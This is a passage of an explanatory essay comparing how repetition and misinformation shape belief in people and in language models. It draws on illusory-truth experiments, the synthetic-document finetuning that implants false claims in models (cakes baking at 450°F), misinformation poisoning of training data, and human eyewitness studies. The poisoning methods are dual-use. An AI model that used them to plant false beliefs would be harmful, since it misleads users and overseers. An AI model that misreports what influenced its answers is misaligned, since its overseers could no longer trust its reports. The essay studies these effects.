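Many real reports fall in between. Suppose that each later source copies the first with probability $c$ and otherwise checks independently, and that all of them report the same thing. Each later report then multiplies the odds by

$\dfrac{c + 0.8(1 - c)}{c + 0.2(1 - c)}$

| Chance that each later source copied the first | Effect of each later report on the odds | Probability after three matching reports |
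|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 4 | 98.5% |
| 50% | × 1.5 | 90% |
| 90% | × 1.07 | 82% |
| 100% | × 1 | 80% |

The same reasoning applies when one source repeats itself. A friend who sometimes misspeaks is unlikely to make the same slip on two different days, so hearing a claim from her twice is evidence that she meant it. But if she has misread a timetable, she will give the same wrong time every day, so hearing it again is not evidence that the train leaves then.

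Repetition should reduce belief if a source is usually wrong. If three independent sources, each right only 20 percent of the time, report the same statement, each report divides the odds that it is true by 4, and the probability falls from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested this case in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people. Repetition increased belief substantially less when most statements were false than when most were true. In the mostly false condition, most people showed no such increase, and some believed repeated statements less.

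In the meta-analysis, the share of true statements in a study made almost no difference to the effect, which seems to contradict this result. But a direct comparison within one large experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison across studies that differ in many other ways. Participants in most studies also had little chance to notice how many statements were true, because researchers chose statements that few people could check.

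Believing a repeated claim more is rational when the repetitions come at least partly from separate checks. In the usual laboratory study, however, an experimenter shows someone the same trivia statement twice. The second showing is only a copy, so it shouldn't change the odds that the statement is true. People who believe it more are applying a habit that works outside the laboratory, when repeated claims are partly independent. This explanation also doesn't easily account for why repetition would influence people who already know the answer, unless they are somewhat unsure of it.

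To use the rule correctly, a reader has to know where each report came from and therefore which ones are copies. If the agent in the server example has copied its guess of 4.2 into three files, the three notes are no stronger evidence than the original guess. Without source labels, they could look the same as notes from three separate checks of the server.

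## How repetition affects a language model's answers

Some language models, like people, tend to rate a statement as truer when it is repeated. The size of this effect depends on the model and on how it encounters the repetition.

### Copies, rereadings and training data

A language model can encounter a repeated statement in three ways. Its context window can contain several copies at once, an agent can reread a single copy in successive sessions, or a developer can train the model on text that contains the statement many times.

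Rereading alone can't make an agent more confident. The probability that a model gives a particular answer depends on its weights $W$ and on the text in its context window, $C$:

$P(\text{answer} \mid W, C)$

Ordinary use doesn't change $W$. If the agent opens the note "Server runs version 4.2" on Monday and again on Friday, with the same text around it, then $C$ is the same too, and "4.2" has the same probability on both days. The probability would still be the same at the fiftieth reading, although the wording of the replies may vary because programs usually pick each token partly at random. People are different because each reading leaves a trace in their memory.

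An agent's confidence can grow from session to session if it also writes to its notes. Suppose every session that uses the version number adds a line such as "Planned the backup for version 4.2." After ten such sessions the notes contain the guess eleven times, and the next session may load all eleven lines into one context window. A session might also rewrite the original note as "Server runs version 4.2, consistent with earlier sessions", although the earlier sessions only reread it. In both cases the notes have changed but the model hasn't, so a person can still find the added text and delete it.

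### Tests of the illusory truth effect in models

In 2023, Lewis Griffin and colleagues adapted the 1977 experiment by Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino for text-davinci-003, a language model that OpenAI has since retired. The model rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, but repetition had no reliable effect on how interesting, important or positive it rated them.

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four newer models with the same 100 statements. Each model first played a social media user. It saw five news feeds of four posts each, and could comment on, share or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, while 15 others appeared once each. In the same context window, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones on a scale from 1 to 7.

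Every statement took a turn as the repeated one, with ten different sets of surrounding posts and three identical runs of each. Separate runs collected ratings of truth, importance, sentiment and interest. The team tested three of the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the fourth at one setting. That made seven combinations of model and temperature, and the total number of ratings was

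$7 \times 4 \times 100 \times 10 \times 3 \times 4 = 336{,}000$

The other three ratings help separate the illusory truth effect from the mere exposure effect, in which people rate something more favourably overall because it is familiar. The table shows how many points higher each model rated repeated statements than new ones on the seven-point scale.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Sentiment | Interest | Interpretation by Bouleimen and colleagues |
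|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.70 | +0.08 | Illusory truth effect |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.38 | +0.53 | Mere exposure effect |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.11 | Small illusory truth effect, reversed exposure effect |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.04 (not reliable) | 0.00 (not reliable) | −0.08 | −0.26 | No effect on truth |

For Gemma and Qwen, the effect on truth ratings is larger than the 0.68 points that Henderson, Simons and Barr found when they tested people immediately. But the models had seen the statement five times, and the people had seen it only once.

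Gemma and Qwen differ less than their labels suggest. Repetition raised all four ratings in both models, and truth ratings rose by almost the same amount. The models differ mainly in whether truth or importance ratings rose most. Anyone worried about an agent trusting repeated claims has equal reason to worry about either model.

The size of the effect also depended on how plausible a statement seemed without repetition. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a line to each model's average ratings. For Gemma's truth ratings at the higher temperature, it was

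$r' = r + 0.87 - 0.37\,(r - 4)$

where $r$ is the average rating of a statement when it was new and $r'$ its average rating when repeated. A statement that Gemma would have rated 2 rose to about 3.6, one at the midpoint of 4 rose to about 4.9, and one at 6 rose by only 0.1. Repetition therefore moved Gemma most on the statements it would otherwise have doubted.

Temperature made no reliable difference, and the three identical runs gave nearly identical ratings. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25 percent of the variation in ratings and the choice of statement for 24 percent, while repetition, the kind of rating and the model together accounted for only 6 percent.

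The experiment compared five exposures with none, so it can't show whether five had more effect than one would have. The models could also comment on the repeated post or share it up to five times before rating it, so some of the increase may reflect consistency with those reactions. All four models are small and none is among the leading models of 2026. GPT-5 nano's resistance to repetition doesn't imply that related models resist persuasion in general. Bouleimen and colleagues cite another study that found a 54.7 percent shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion.

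### What the first copy does

Other experiments suggest that a single appearance of a claim produces much of the effect. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models judged statements with and without a short passage in the context window. One passage described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent full changes of lubricating fluid. On average, the models accepted 13.7 percent of false statements without a passage and 28.2 percent with one. Their acceptance of true statements hardly changed, but it was already 88.6 percent and had little room to rise.

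*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested research agents built from six combinations of model and agent software, and varied the number of misleading documents they encountered. The table shows how often the agents reached the false conclusion.

| Misleading documents | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False conclusions | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

A single document produced about 90 percent of the largest effect, and the effect fell slightly beyond three documents. People also respond most to the first exposure, but in Hassan and Barber's experiments later repetitions added proportionally more than they did for the agents. The explanation for the agents may be simpler. None of them reached the false conclusion without a document, so the first one gave them an answer they didn't have and later ones added no new information.

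### Paraphrases and independent documents

Documents by different authors should persuade more than rewordings of one document. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models respond this way, using 1,635 yes-or-no questions on which web pages disagree, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory.

A model first answered 200 of these questions, chosen at random, without any documents. For each one, it then received up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. These were either paragraphs from different web pages or a language model's paraphrases of a single paragraph. Naphade recorded whether the model changed its answer and, if so, how many documents that took on average.

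| Model | Changed its answer: different documents | Changed its answer: paraphrases | Documents needed: different | Documents needed: paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in all four models, but different documents had an effect in smaller numbers. For Llama, different documents were more effective when there were only one or two, and paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. Naphade concludes that models treat repetition as if it were agreement among sources, and compares this with the illusory truth effect.

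The comparison may favour the paraphrases. The average question had fewer than five web paragraphs on each side, whereas a language model can write as many paraphrases as a test allows. The different documents may therefore have run out first, which would have given them fewer chances to change the answer. An automatic grader also rated three quarters of the web paragraphs as weak evidence, and a paraphrase may state a rambling paragraph's point more clearly than the original does. The results still count against the idea that models reliably discount copies, because a model that did so would hardly change its answer after a second or later paraphrase.

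When the context already contained one document on each side, the models needed more additional documents to change their answers and changed them less often. In that case, Llama gave relatively more weight to different documents than to paraphrases, but some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases. Further copies of 4.2 may therefore affect an agent whose notes contain both 3.9 and 4.2 less than an agent whose notes contain only the guess.

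Asking models to reason step by step about the documents did not help, changing the average probability of answering "yes" by less than half a percentage point. Models were also poor at identifying what had influenced them. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one that affected Llama's answer most, then asked Llama to name it. Llama was right on 26 percent of 200 questions, compared with roughly 11 percent expected from guessing among about nine documents. An agent's answer about which of its notes led it to version 4.2 is therefore weak evidence of which note actually did.

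### Endless repetition

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* that repeating a claim, however many times, cannot always make a common type of language model accept it. They studied a prompt that consists of a question, the same assertion repeated $N$ times, and a cue for the answer. As $N$ grows, the model's internal state at the end of the prompt approaches a fixed limit, and so do the probabilities of its possible answers. Depending on the question, the limit favours either the asserted answer or the answer the model would have given without the assertion, and in the second case no number of copies will change it.

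The main reason is that a model combines information from earlier tokens by taking weighted averages, a process known as attention. It gives each token a score and raises $e$ to the power of that score to get a weight. A score of 2 gives a weight of about 7.4, and a score of 0 gives a weight of 1. In a simplified, invented example, the original text has a weight of 7.4 and each copy of the claim has a weight of 1. The share of attention that goes to $n$ copies is then

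$\dfrac{n}{n + 7.4}$

The copies' share of the weight in the average is 12 percent for one copy, 57 percent for ten and 93 percent for a hundred. Copies can therefore dominate the average, but their combined influence is limited because their share can't exceed 100 percent.

The copies change the model's answer only if they outweigh the rest of its calculation. Suppose the rest of the calculation gives 3.9 a 2-point lead over 4.2, and the copies add points for 4.2 in proportion to their share of attention. The table shows the lead of 4.2 in two cases. A negative number means the model still answers 3.9.

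| Copies of "4.2" | Share of attention | Lead of 4.2 if copies can add up to 3 points | Lead of 4.2 if copies can add up to 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | −1.64 | −1.82 |
| 10 | 57% | −0.28 | −1.14 |
| 100 | 93% | +0.79 | −0.60 |
| No limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches +1.00 | Approaches −0.50 |

With a maximum of 3 points, the answer changes at the fifteenth copy. With a maximum of 1.5 points, it never changes.

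A real model has many layers, and each copy also takes in information from the copies before it. Hu and colleagues therefore work layer by layer, showing that copies far into the repeated stretch end up with nearly identical internal states, so the averaging argument applies again in the next layer. The proof assumes an infinite context window, bounded internal values, and a standard way to encode how far apart two tokens are.

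Hu and colleagues also tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on up to 1,000 copies. Some answers changed almost at once, some only after many copies, and some not at all. At least 87 percent of the layers in every model had settled by 1,000 copies under a loose criterion. Under the strictest one, 34 to 95 percent had settled, depending on the model and the questions, so many layers were still shifting slightly. The team estimated each limit from a model's internal state and used it to predict whether repetition would make the model prefer the asserted answer. At 1,000 copies, these predictions were correct 80 percent of the time on average in cases where the assertion would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

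The paper concludes that repeated assertions do not work like accumulating evidence. Even with a limit on their influence, a model could still treat copies incorrectly, since it might keep its answer through the first ten copies and give it up later. The theorem also covers only exact copies in one unbroken block. An agent's notes are more likely to repeat a claim in different words and different files, which is closer to Naphade's paraphrases.

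### False statements in training data

Training can make repetition last, because it changes the weights. At each step, the training program adjusts them to make the next token of the training text more probable. Suppose that a question appears in the text with one answer 60 percent of the time and with another answer 40 percent of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives the more common answer, then the average error that training tries to reduce is

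$-0.6 \ln p - 0.4 \ln (1 - p)$

This expression is smallest when $p = 0.6$. A model with no other information will therefore learn to reproduce the frequencies in its training text, regardless of which answer is true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models do any better than this. Small models learned from mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In some training sets the errors were random. In others, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability:

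$\text{share} = \dfrac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$

The sum covers every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced, so a model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50 percent.

When errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answer in 59 percent of comparisons. When errors followed a consistent false rule, the figure was 49 percent, so the model had no preference for the truth. Later models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with roughly 55 to 57 percent for random errors and 49 to 51 percent for a consistent false rule. The model's preference then depended on which kind of solution was more frequent. When solutions that followed the false rule outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false solution in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 to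 20 it did so in 90 percent.

In one exception, a false rule altered only the first multiplication in a solution, and the 86-million-parameter model still slightly favoured the correct answer. Krestnikov does not know why. The models were also tiny by current standards and were trained only on these problems. The distinction between scattered and consistent errors is still relevant to notes, because an agent that copies the same guess from file to file produces consistent errors, whereas guessing afresh each time would produce scattered ones.

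Larger models that already have general knowledge can also learn false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then tested whether the trained model used the claim in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it defended the claim when challenged.

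The trained model did both for most claims. Telling the model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles had little effect. When a false claim appeared in the prompt instead of the training data, the model also used it, but often gave it up when challenged the same way. In a separate test with a reasoning model, longer reasoning didn't reliably weaken claims learned in training.

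The model typically began to answer in line with a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. With the total amount of training held constant, repeating a smaller set of documents more often worked about as well as using a larger set when the claim was plausible. For one implausible claim, however, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 lowered the share of answers that agreed with it from 80 to 50 percent. Variety also helped the model apply a claim in indirectly related situations.

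Information about the source made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the model learned the claims about equally well. They also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened the model's belief only in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. The model still learned more plausible claims, even when an added summary pointed out exactly which parts were false.

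The model could recognise the warnings, and it readily identified the documents as false when the team asked whether they were trustworthy. Apparently it either didn't use this ability during training or used it without any effect on what it learned. In people, by contrast, learning that a particular statement is false usually reduces or even reverses the effect of repetition. One method did prevent the model from learning the claims. The team trained it on conversations in which the developer said the claims were false and instructed the model to pretend they were true. Without those instructions, the model then answered correctly.

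### Losing the source in training

A model that learns a claim in training can also fail to identify where the claim came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared a false statement in a prompt with one that a model had learned from about 10,000 documents. When the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B followed a false statement in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source, while a version trained on the statement presented it as its own knowledge.

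The two versions also differed internally. Sutradhar and Roger translated the models' internal states into words and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These words appeared often when the ordinary model processed a false statement in its prompt, but much less often when a trained model repeated the false statement it had learned. The trained model still represented other false statements as false, however. Training on a single false statement also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones.

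A model that retains a claim from training without its source resembles a person who has forgotten a source more closely than an agent rereading a file does, because in both the model and the person the loss happens inside the system that does the remembering. The comparison is limited because people form a memory of an event and often lose its source later, while a model trained on thousands of documents may never have stored the claim's source in a usable form.

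### Notes that become training data

These findings matter for an agent only if a developer later trains a model on the agent's notes or transcripts. The experiments used documents that researchers created for the purpose, so the results are only indirect evidence about notes.

One note about one server would probably make no difference, because the model in Slocum and colleagues' experiments needed thousands of documents. The risk is greater when many agents make the same mistake, for instance because they all read the same misleading manual. If a developer collects their transcripts, the claim may appear thousands of times in different contexts, which is roughly how Slocum and colleagues designed their training sets. A model would also learn a claim about an obscure program easily, because nothing it had learned before would contradict the claim.

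Slocum and colleagues found that a model absorbed a false claim less strongly when they trained it only on the assistant's side of conversations than when they also trained it on the user's side. Developers could use this method to limit what a model absorbs from web pages and other people's messages. It would protect less against the agent's own guesses, because they are part of the assistant's side.

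A source label may also lose its value when a model is trained on its notes. When the model opens a note marked "guess, not checked", the warning is in its context window. But training on many such notes might teach it the guessed number without the warning, as happened with plausible claims in the labelled documents.

Deleting notes after a model has been trained on them would not remove what it learned, and a false claim might be hard to find in its answers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), researchers trained models on false posts about fires that reported 183 arson arrests. Afterwards, 15 of 36 answers about the fires asserted that such arrests had taken place, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected material. Thirteen of the 15 were responses to questions that did not mention arson. The number of arrests varied between answers,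 so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of those that repeated the false story.

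## How later misinformation changes what people report

In experiments on the misinformation effect, people witness an event and later encounter false details about it. They can compare those details with their own memory, which people rating repeated trivia usually can't do. Psychologists agree that people still report the false details, but have long disagreed about what happens to the original memory.

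### Car crashes and road signs

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 45 students seven short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied. The average estimate was 40.5 miles per hour when the verb was "smashed", 34.0 when it was "hit" and 31.8 when it was "contacted".

These estimates could have differed without any change in memory, because a student hesitating between 30 and 40 might have taken "smashed" as a hint. Loftus and Palmer showed 150 more students a single film. They asked 50 how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the other 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film contained none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and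 6 in the group not asked about speed. Most students in every group answered correctly. The speed question did not mention glass, so students who reported it had probably inferred it from the idea of a violent crash, much as Johnson's listeners inferred that the spy's document burned.

*Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (Loftus, Miller and Burns, 1978) stated the false detail in a question. 195 students saw 30 colour slides of a red Datsun that turns a corner and knocks down a pedestrian. In one slide, about half the students saw the car stopped at a stop sign, and the others saw it stopped at a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the sign. This question named the type of sign, and for about half the students it named the wrong one. Because the question was about a passing car,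 they had little reason to think about the sign.

After 20 minutes with an unrelated story, the students chose between two nearly identical slides, one with each sign. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75 percent chose correctly, compared with 41 percent of those whose question had named the wrong one. Guessing would have produced 50 percent, so the false detail pushed some students toward the wrong slide rather than just leaving them unsure. According to FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, Wiechert and colleagues replicated the result in 2025.

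The students might have remembered the sign but chosen the other one to please the experimenter. To test this, Loftus and colleagues repeated the procedure with 90 people, then revealed that some questionnaires had named a sign. They asked everyone which sign they had seen and which one, if any, their questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, only two now said they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is fair evidence against deliberate compliance, although some people may have stuck to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. The result doesn't rule out that people had no memory of the sign and relied on the questionnaire in good faith.

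The largest experiment, with 648 students, varied when people received the false detail. Some answered the questionnaire straight after the slides, and others answered it just before the final test, which came between 20 minutes and a week later. Among misled students, 46 percent chose correctly when they read the false detail early and 31.5 percent when they read it late. Students who read it late had forgotten more of the slides by then, and the false detail was still fresh when they took the test. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it didn't vary the delay before the questionnaire independently of the delay after it. Loftus and colleagues also cite an experiment on passages about famous people in which false information impaired memory more when it came early, a difference they could not explain.

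Students were generally more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who read the false detail late were more confident when they were wrong. Reading about a sign increased confidence, whether or not it was the correct sign.

A written report can mislead people in the same way as a question. In the last experiment, 80 people watched slides of a different accident and then read a three-paragraph description, supposedly by someone who had looked at the slides for much longer. Some descriptions changed a detail, such as replacing skis against a tree with a shovel. People chose the right slide 55.3 percent of the time for details that the description had changed and 70.8 percent of the time for the others. The effect was weaker than with road signs. Loftus and colleagues suspect this is because people who had imagined a shovel could tell that it was not the one in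 the test slide, whereas all stop signs look alike.

### What becomes of the original memory

Loftus first proposed that the false detail overwrites the original one. On another view, both details stay in memory, but the newer one makes the older one harder to recall. A third possibility is that many people never stored the original detail, so the suggestion fills a gap.

To find out how many people had stored the sign in memory, Loftus and colleagues showed the slides to 90 people and had them add whatever they remembered to a sketch of the scene. Overall, 45 percent drew or named the correct sign. More than half did so when the sketch included a car near the junction, compared with about a third when it did not, so some people remembered the sign but left it out unless prompted.

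Loftus and colleagues took this as evidence that at least half had stored the sign, which counts against the third explanation. But many others may not have remembered it. If only the 45 percent remembered the sign and everyone else accepted the one in the questionnaire, 45 percent of misled people would choose correctly without any memory having changed. The figure in the experiment with 195 students was 41 percent, which is within sampling error of 45 for a group of 100.

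Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made this argument in general form in 1985. Let $m$ be the probability that a person can retrieve the original detail. Someone who can't retrieve it guesses between two options, so a person who has not been misled answers correctly with probability

$P_{\text{control}} = m + \dfrac{1 - m}{2}$

Now suppose that the suggestion leaves $m$ unchanged, but that a share $g$ of the people who can't retrieve the detail choose the suggested one. Misled people then answer correctly with probability

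$P_{\text{misled}} = m + \dfrac{(1 - m)(1 - g)}{2}$

With invented values of 0.4 for $m$ and 0.8 for $g$, 70 percent of the control group and 46 percent of the misled group answer correctly. So a large misinformation effect can occur even if the suggestion doesn't change anyone's memory.

McCloskey and Zaragoza designed a modified test that removes this problem by leaving the suggested detail out of the answer choices. Their participants watched slides of a repairman who steals from an office. If the repairman held a hammer and the later text called it a screwdriver, the standard test offered a choice between a hammer and a screwdriver, while the modified test offered a hammer and a wrench. Without the screwdriver as an option, someone who never noticed the tool has to guess, just as they would in the control group, and someone who remembers the hammer but trusts the text more will choose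 the hammer.

Misled people should therefore do worse on the modified test only if the suggestion has made the original memory unavailable. The table continues the invented example, in which 70 percent of the control group answer correctly on either test.

| Effect of the suggestion | Misled people correct, standard test | Misled people correct, modified test |
|---|---|---|
| Memory unchanged, suggestion fills gaps | 46% | 70% |
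| Half of the original memories unavailable | 28% | 60% |

Over six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found the usual large effect on the standard test, where 37 percent of misled people and 72 percent of the control group were correct. On the modified test, 72 percent of misled people and 75 percent of the control group were correct. They concluded that misleading information does not impair memory for the original event. Their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that suggestions routinely overwrite memories, and it shows that the standard test greatly exaggerates any loss.

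But the modified test can miss small losses. A person who loses the memory still has an even chance of guessing correctly, so in the example, if the suggestion removed one memory in ten, accuracy would fall only from 70 to 68 percent. In 1994, David Payne and colleagues combined 44 experiments that used the modified test and found that misled people were about four percentage points less accurate than control groups. If guessing works as in the formula, about eight in a hundred misled people could no longer retrieve a detail they would otherwise have remembered.

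Response times also suggest some interference. On a modified test, misled people were as accurate as the control group but answered more slowly, whether or not they chose correctly. Other experimenters asked separate yes-or-no questions about all three objects, and misled people were less likely to accept the one they had seen. That result is harder to interpret, because someone who believes the text and knows there was only one tool will say no to the hammer even if they remember it.

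The modified test can't distinguish a memory that is gone from one that is hard to reach, since both would lower the score. Loftus and colleagues had already concluded that their own data couldn't settle this question. Nobody can prove that a memory will never come back, so anyone who thinks it survives can always say that the right cue hasn't been found.

Reversing the order of events gives a clearer argument that overwriting isn't the complete explanation. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson had people read a misleading description before seeing the picture it described, and they still reported details from the text as part of the picture. The text couldn't have overwritten a memory that didn't exist yet. When later researchers repeated this experiment with 48 people, they found the effect when they asked questions in words but not when they tested with pictures, perhaps because the pictures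 helped people recall what they had seen rather than what they had read. Testing with pictures doesn't always remove the effect, though, since Loftus and colleagues found it using slides.

The modified test never offers the suggested detail as an option, so it can show that someone still remembers the hammer, but not whether they also believe they saw a screwdriver.

### Asking where a detail came from

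Lindsay and Johnson tested this belief in 1989 by changing the question. People looked at a picture of an office and then read a description that mentioned some objects that weren't in the picture. One group answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture, and misled people in this group often said yes to the suggested objects. The other group said whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither, and in this group the misinformation effect disappeared.

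The source monitoring framework attributes the difference to the standard people apply. When they answer a yes-or-no question, they can accept an object because it is familiar, but when they choose from a list of possible sources, they are prompted to think about how they encountered it. If this explanation is right, people who said yes to the suggested objects could often have identified the source on a test that asked for it. In signal detection terms, part of the misinformation effect would be due to a lax criterion rather than a low $d'$.

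Lindsay and Johnson tested people under favourable conditions, however. Nuest (1993) points out in *And That's the Way It Was?* that they presented the misleading text immediately after the picture, while real witnesses may testify years after an event. Asking people where a memory came from can only help if they still remember something about its source.

Zaragoza and McCloskey had argued that misled people mostly fill gaps in their memory, but in 1994 Zaragoza and Sean Lane reported five experiments in which some people came to remember seeing details they had only read. The researchers explicitly asked where each detail came from, so people could recognise a detail and attribute it to the later text or questions, but some still claimed to have seen it. The size of this effect varied, and many people who had encountered a suggestion did not make the error.

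People were more likely to remember a false detail as something they had seen when it appeared in a question about the event than when it appeared in a narrative. To answer a question, they have to call the scene to mind, and they may picture the false detail in it. Their memory of the suggestion then has visual features, like a memory of something seen. A leading question about what a witness saw may therefore do more harm than a false statement in a report the witness reads.

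Repetition makes these false memories more convincing. In 1996, Zaragoza and Karen Mitchell showed people a video of a burglary and then asked questions that contained false details. Some details appeared in three questions, some in one and some in none. People were more likely to claim with confidence that they remembered a detail from the video if they had encountered it in three questions rather than one. In a second experiment, repetition also made people more likely to report that they consciously recollected seeing the detail. Both results held at each of the three delays they tested.

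This goes beyond the illusory truth effect, which can occur without any memory of an event. A juror might notice that a statement sounds familiar and discount it, but a witness who pictures the burglar with a gun seems to have first-hand evidence.

### Changing people's own records

In all these experiments, the false detail came from someone else's text or questions. An agent's notes are more like a file that a person has reason to trust because they wrote it. Risko, Kelly and colleagues, in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, tested whether people notice when somebody changes such a file.

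Students at the University of Waterloo listened to lists of about 20 unrelated words and typed each word into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. Afterwards they got the file back and used it to report which words they had heard. The file was accurate for the first three lists. While the students counted after the fourth list, a researcher secretly added a word to the file, either at the start or in the middle.

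In the first two experiments, students copied the words they had heard onto paper and rated their confidence in each. All of them copied the added word. Copying alone is weak evidence of belief, since 19 of the 72 students in the first experiment wrote the word down but gave it a confidence of zero. In the third experiment, students saw the words one at a time and judged whether they had heard each one.

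The table gives the results for the added word. The first percentage column shows how many students rated the word at least 50 percent likely to have been on the list or, in the third experiment, said they had probably or definitely heard it. The next column shows how many at least partly described the change when the researchers asked whether anything about the final list had stood out.

| Experiment and position | Believed they had heard it, with the file | Mentioned the change when asked about the list | Picked it out when told of a possible addition | Accepted it later, without the file |
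|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, start of list | 47% | 44% | 53% | Not tested |
| First, middle | 86% | 14% | 28% | Not tested |
| Second, middle | 53% | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| Third, start of list | 77% | 5% | 27% | 50% |
| Third, middle | 78% | 5% | 18% | 45% |

In most conditions, students were poor at detecting the added word, although they had typed the real words less than a minute before. Random guessing would have identified the added word about 5 percent of the time, so some people retained useful information even if they had not mentioned a change. In the first experiment, students were more suspicious of a word at the start of the list, partly because they were less confident about first words in general. The third experiment found no clear effect of position.

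In the second and third experiments, Risko and colleagues took away the file and gave the students a surprise test of their own memory. The 40 students in the second experiment accepted the added word 60 percent of the time and the real words from the final list 66 percent of the time, a difference too small to be reliable. In the third, with 120 students, the rates were about 48 and 70 percent. Students accepted words they had never encountered only 2.5 percent of the time in the second experiment and 4 percent in the third.

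These later errors are mistakes about source. The students had read the added word in the file or on the screen, and in the second experiment they had also written it down, but they wrongly believed that they had heard it with the rest of the fourth list. They also attributed words from the third list to the fourth 40 percent of the time in the second experiment and 35 percent in the third. They accepted the added word more often than they made this error, but the difference was no longer reliable after a correction for the number of comparisons. The experiments therefore provide clear evidence that a false entry gets into people's memories, but only weak evidence that people mistake it for a real one more often than they confuse two real lists.

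In the third experiment, students who had accepted the added word while using the file accepted it again later 54 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those who had not. This fits a principle from research on the misinformation effect called discrepancy detection, which holds that false information is more likely to change what people remember if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with the original. The difference may also arise because some people readily say yes and tend to do so on both tests.

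Risko and colleagues suggest several reasons why people trust an altered file. People who expect to have a file make less effort to remember its contents, so they have little to check it against. They also expect to have forgotten some entries, so an unfamiliar word doesn't alarm them. Finally, the file in these experiments had already been accurate three times in a row.

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, tested two of these reasons with much the same procedure. People were less likely to accept a word added to their file after learning that somebody had already altered the file once. They were also less likely to accept one if the researchers had warned them, before they studied the list, that they would not have the file at the test. The file was available after all, but the warning had presumably led them to memorise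 the words, so they had a memory to check it against.

Witness statements are a more realistic case, because people rely on them long after an event. In 2016, Kevin Cochran and colleagues showed people slides of crimes and then asked them either to report details or to identify a suspect in a line-up. They later showed participants altered versions of their own answers. Most participants didn't notice the changes, and their memories had shifted towards the altered answers when they were tested again. Unlike in the usual misinformation experiment, the false detail appeared to be the witness's own testimony, so doubting its source would have meant doubting themselves.

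Suppose the agent in the server example had read version 3.9 off the server and noted it correctly, and somebody then changed the note to 4.2. Risko's students had their own memory as a second record, which helped 18 to 53 percent of them pick out the false word. An agent that starts a new session with only the altered note has no second record, so it can't do better than guess unless something in the file looks odd. The change erased the old value from that file, whereas psychologists could never establish that misinformation erased the memory of the stop sign.

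## How false details in a transcript enter an agent's notes

Risko's students accepted a false word because somebody had altered their file. An agent's notes can contain a false detail even if nobody tampers with them, because the model may copy it from an inaccurate transcript. Zou tested this by altering the transcripts an agent used to write its notes.

### Ten simulated days

Zou's experiment began as a test of a theory about dreams. In 2021, Erik Hoel proposed that dreams distort the day's events to keep the brain from learning them too literally, much as engineers add noise to training data so that a neural network doesn't memorise it. If this also held for agents, one that wrote notes from a distorted transcript would lose little of what it remembered and would do better in new situations.

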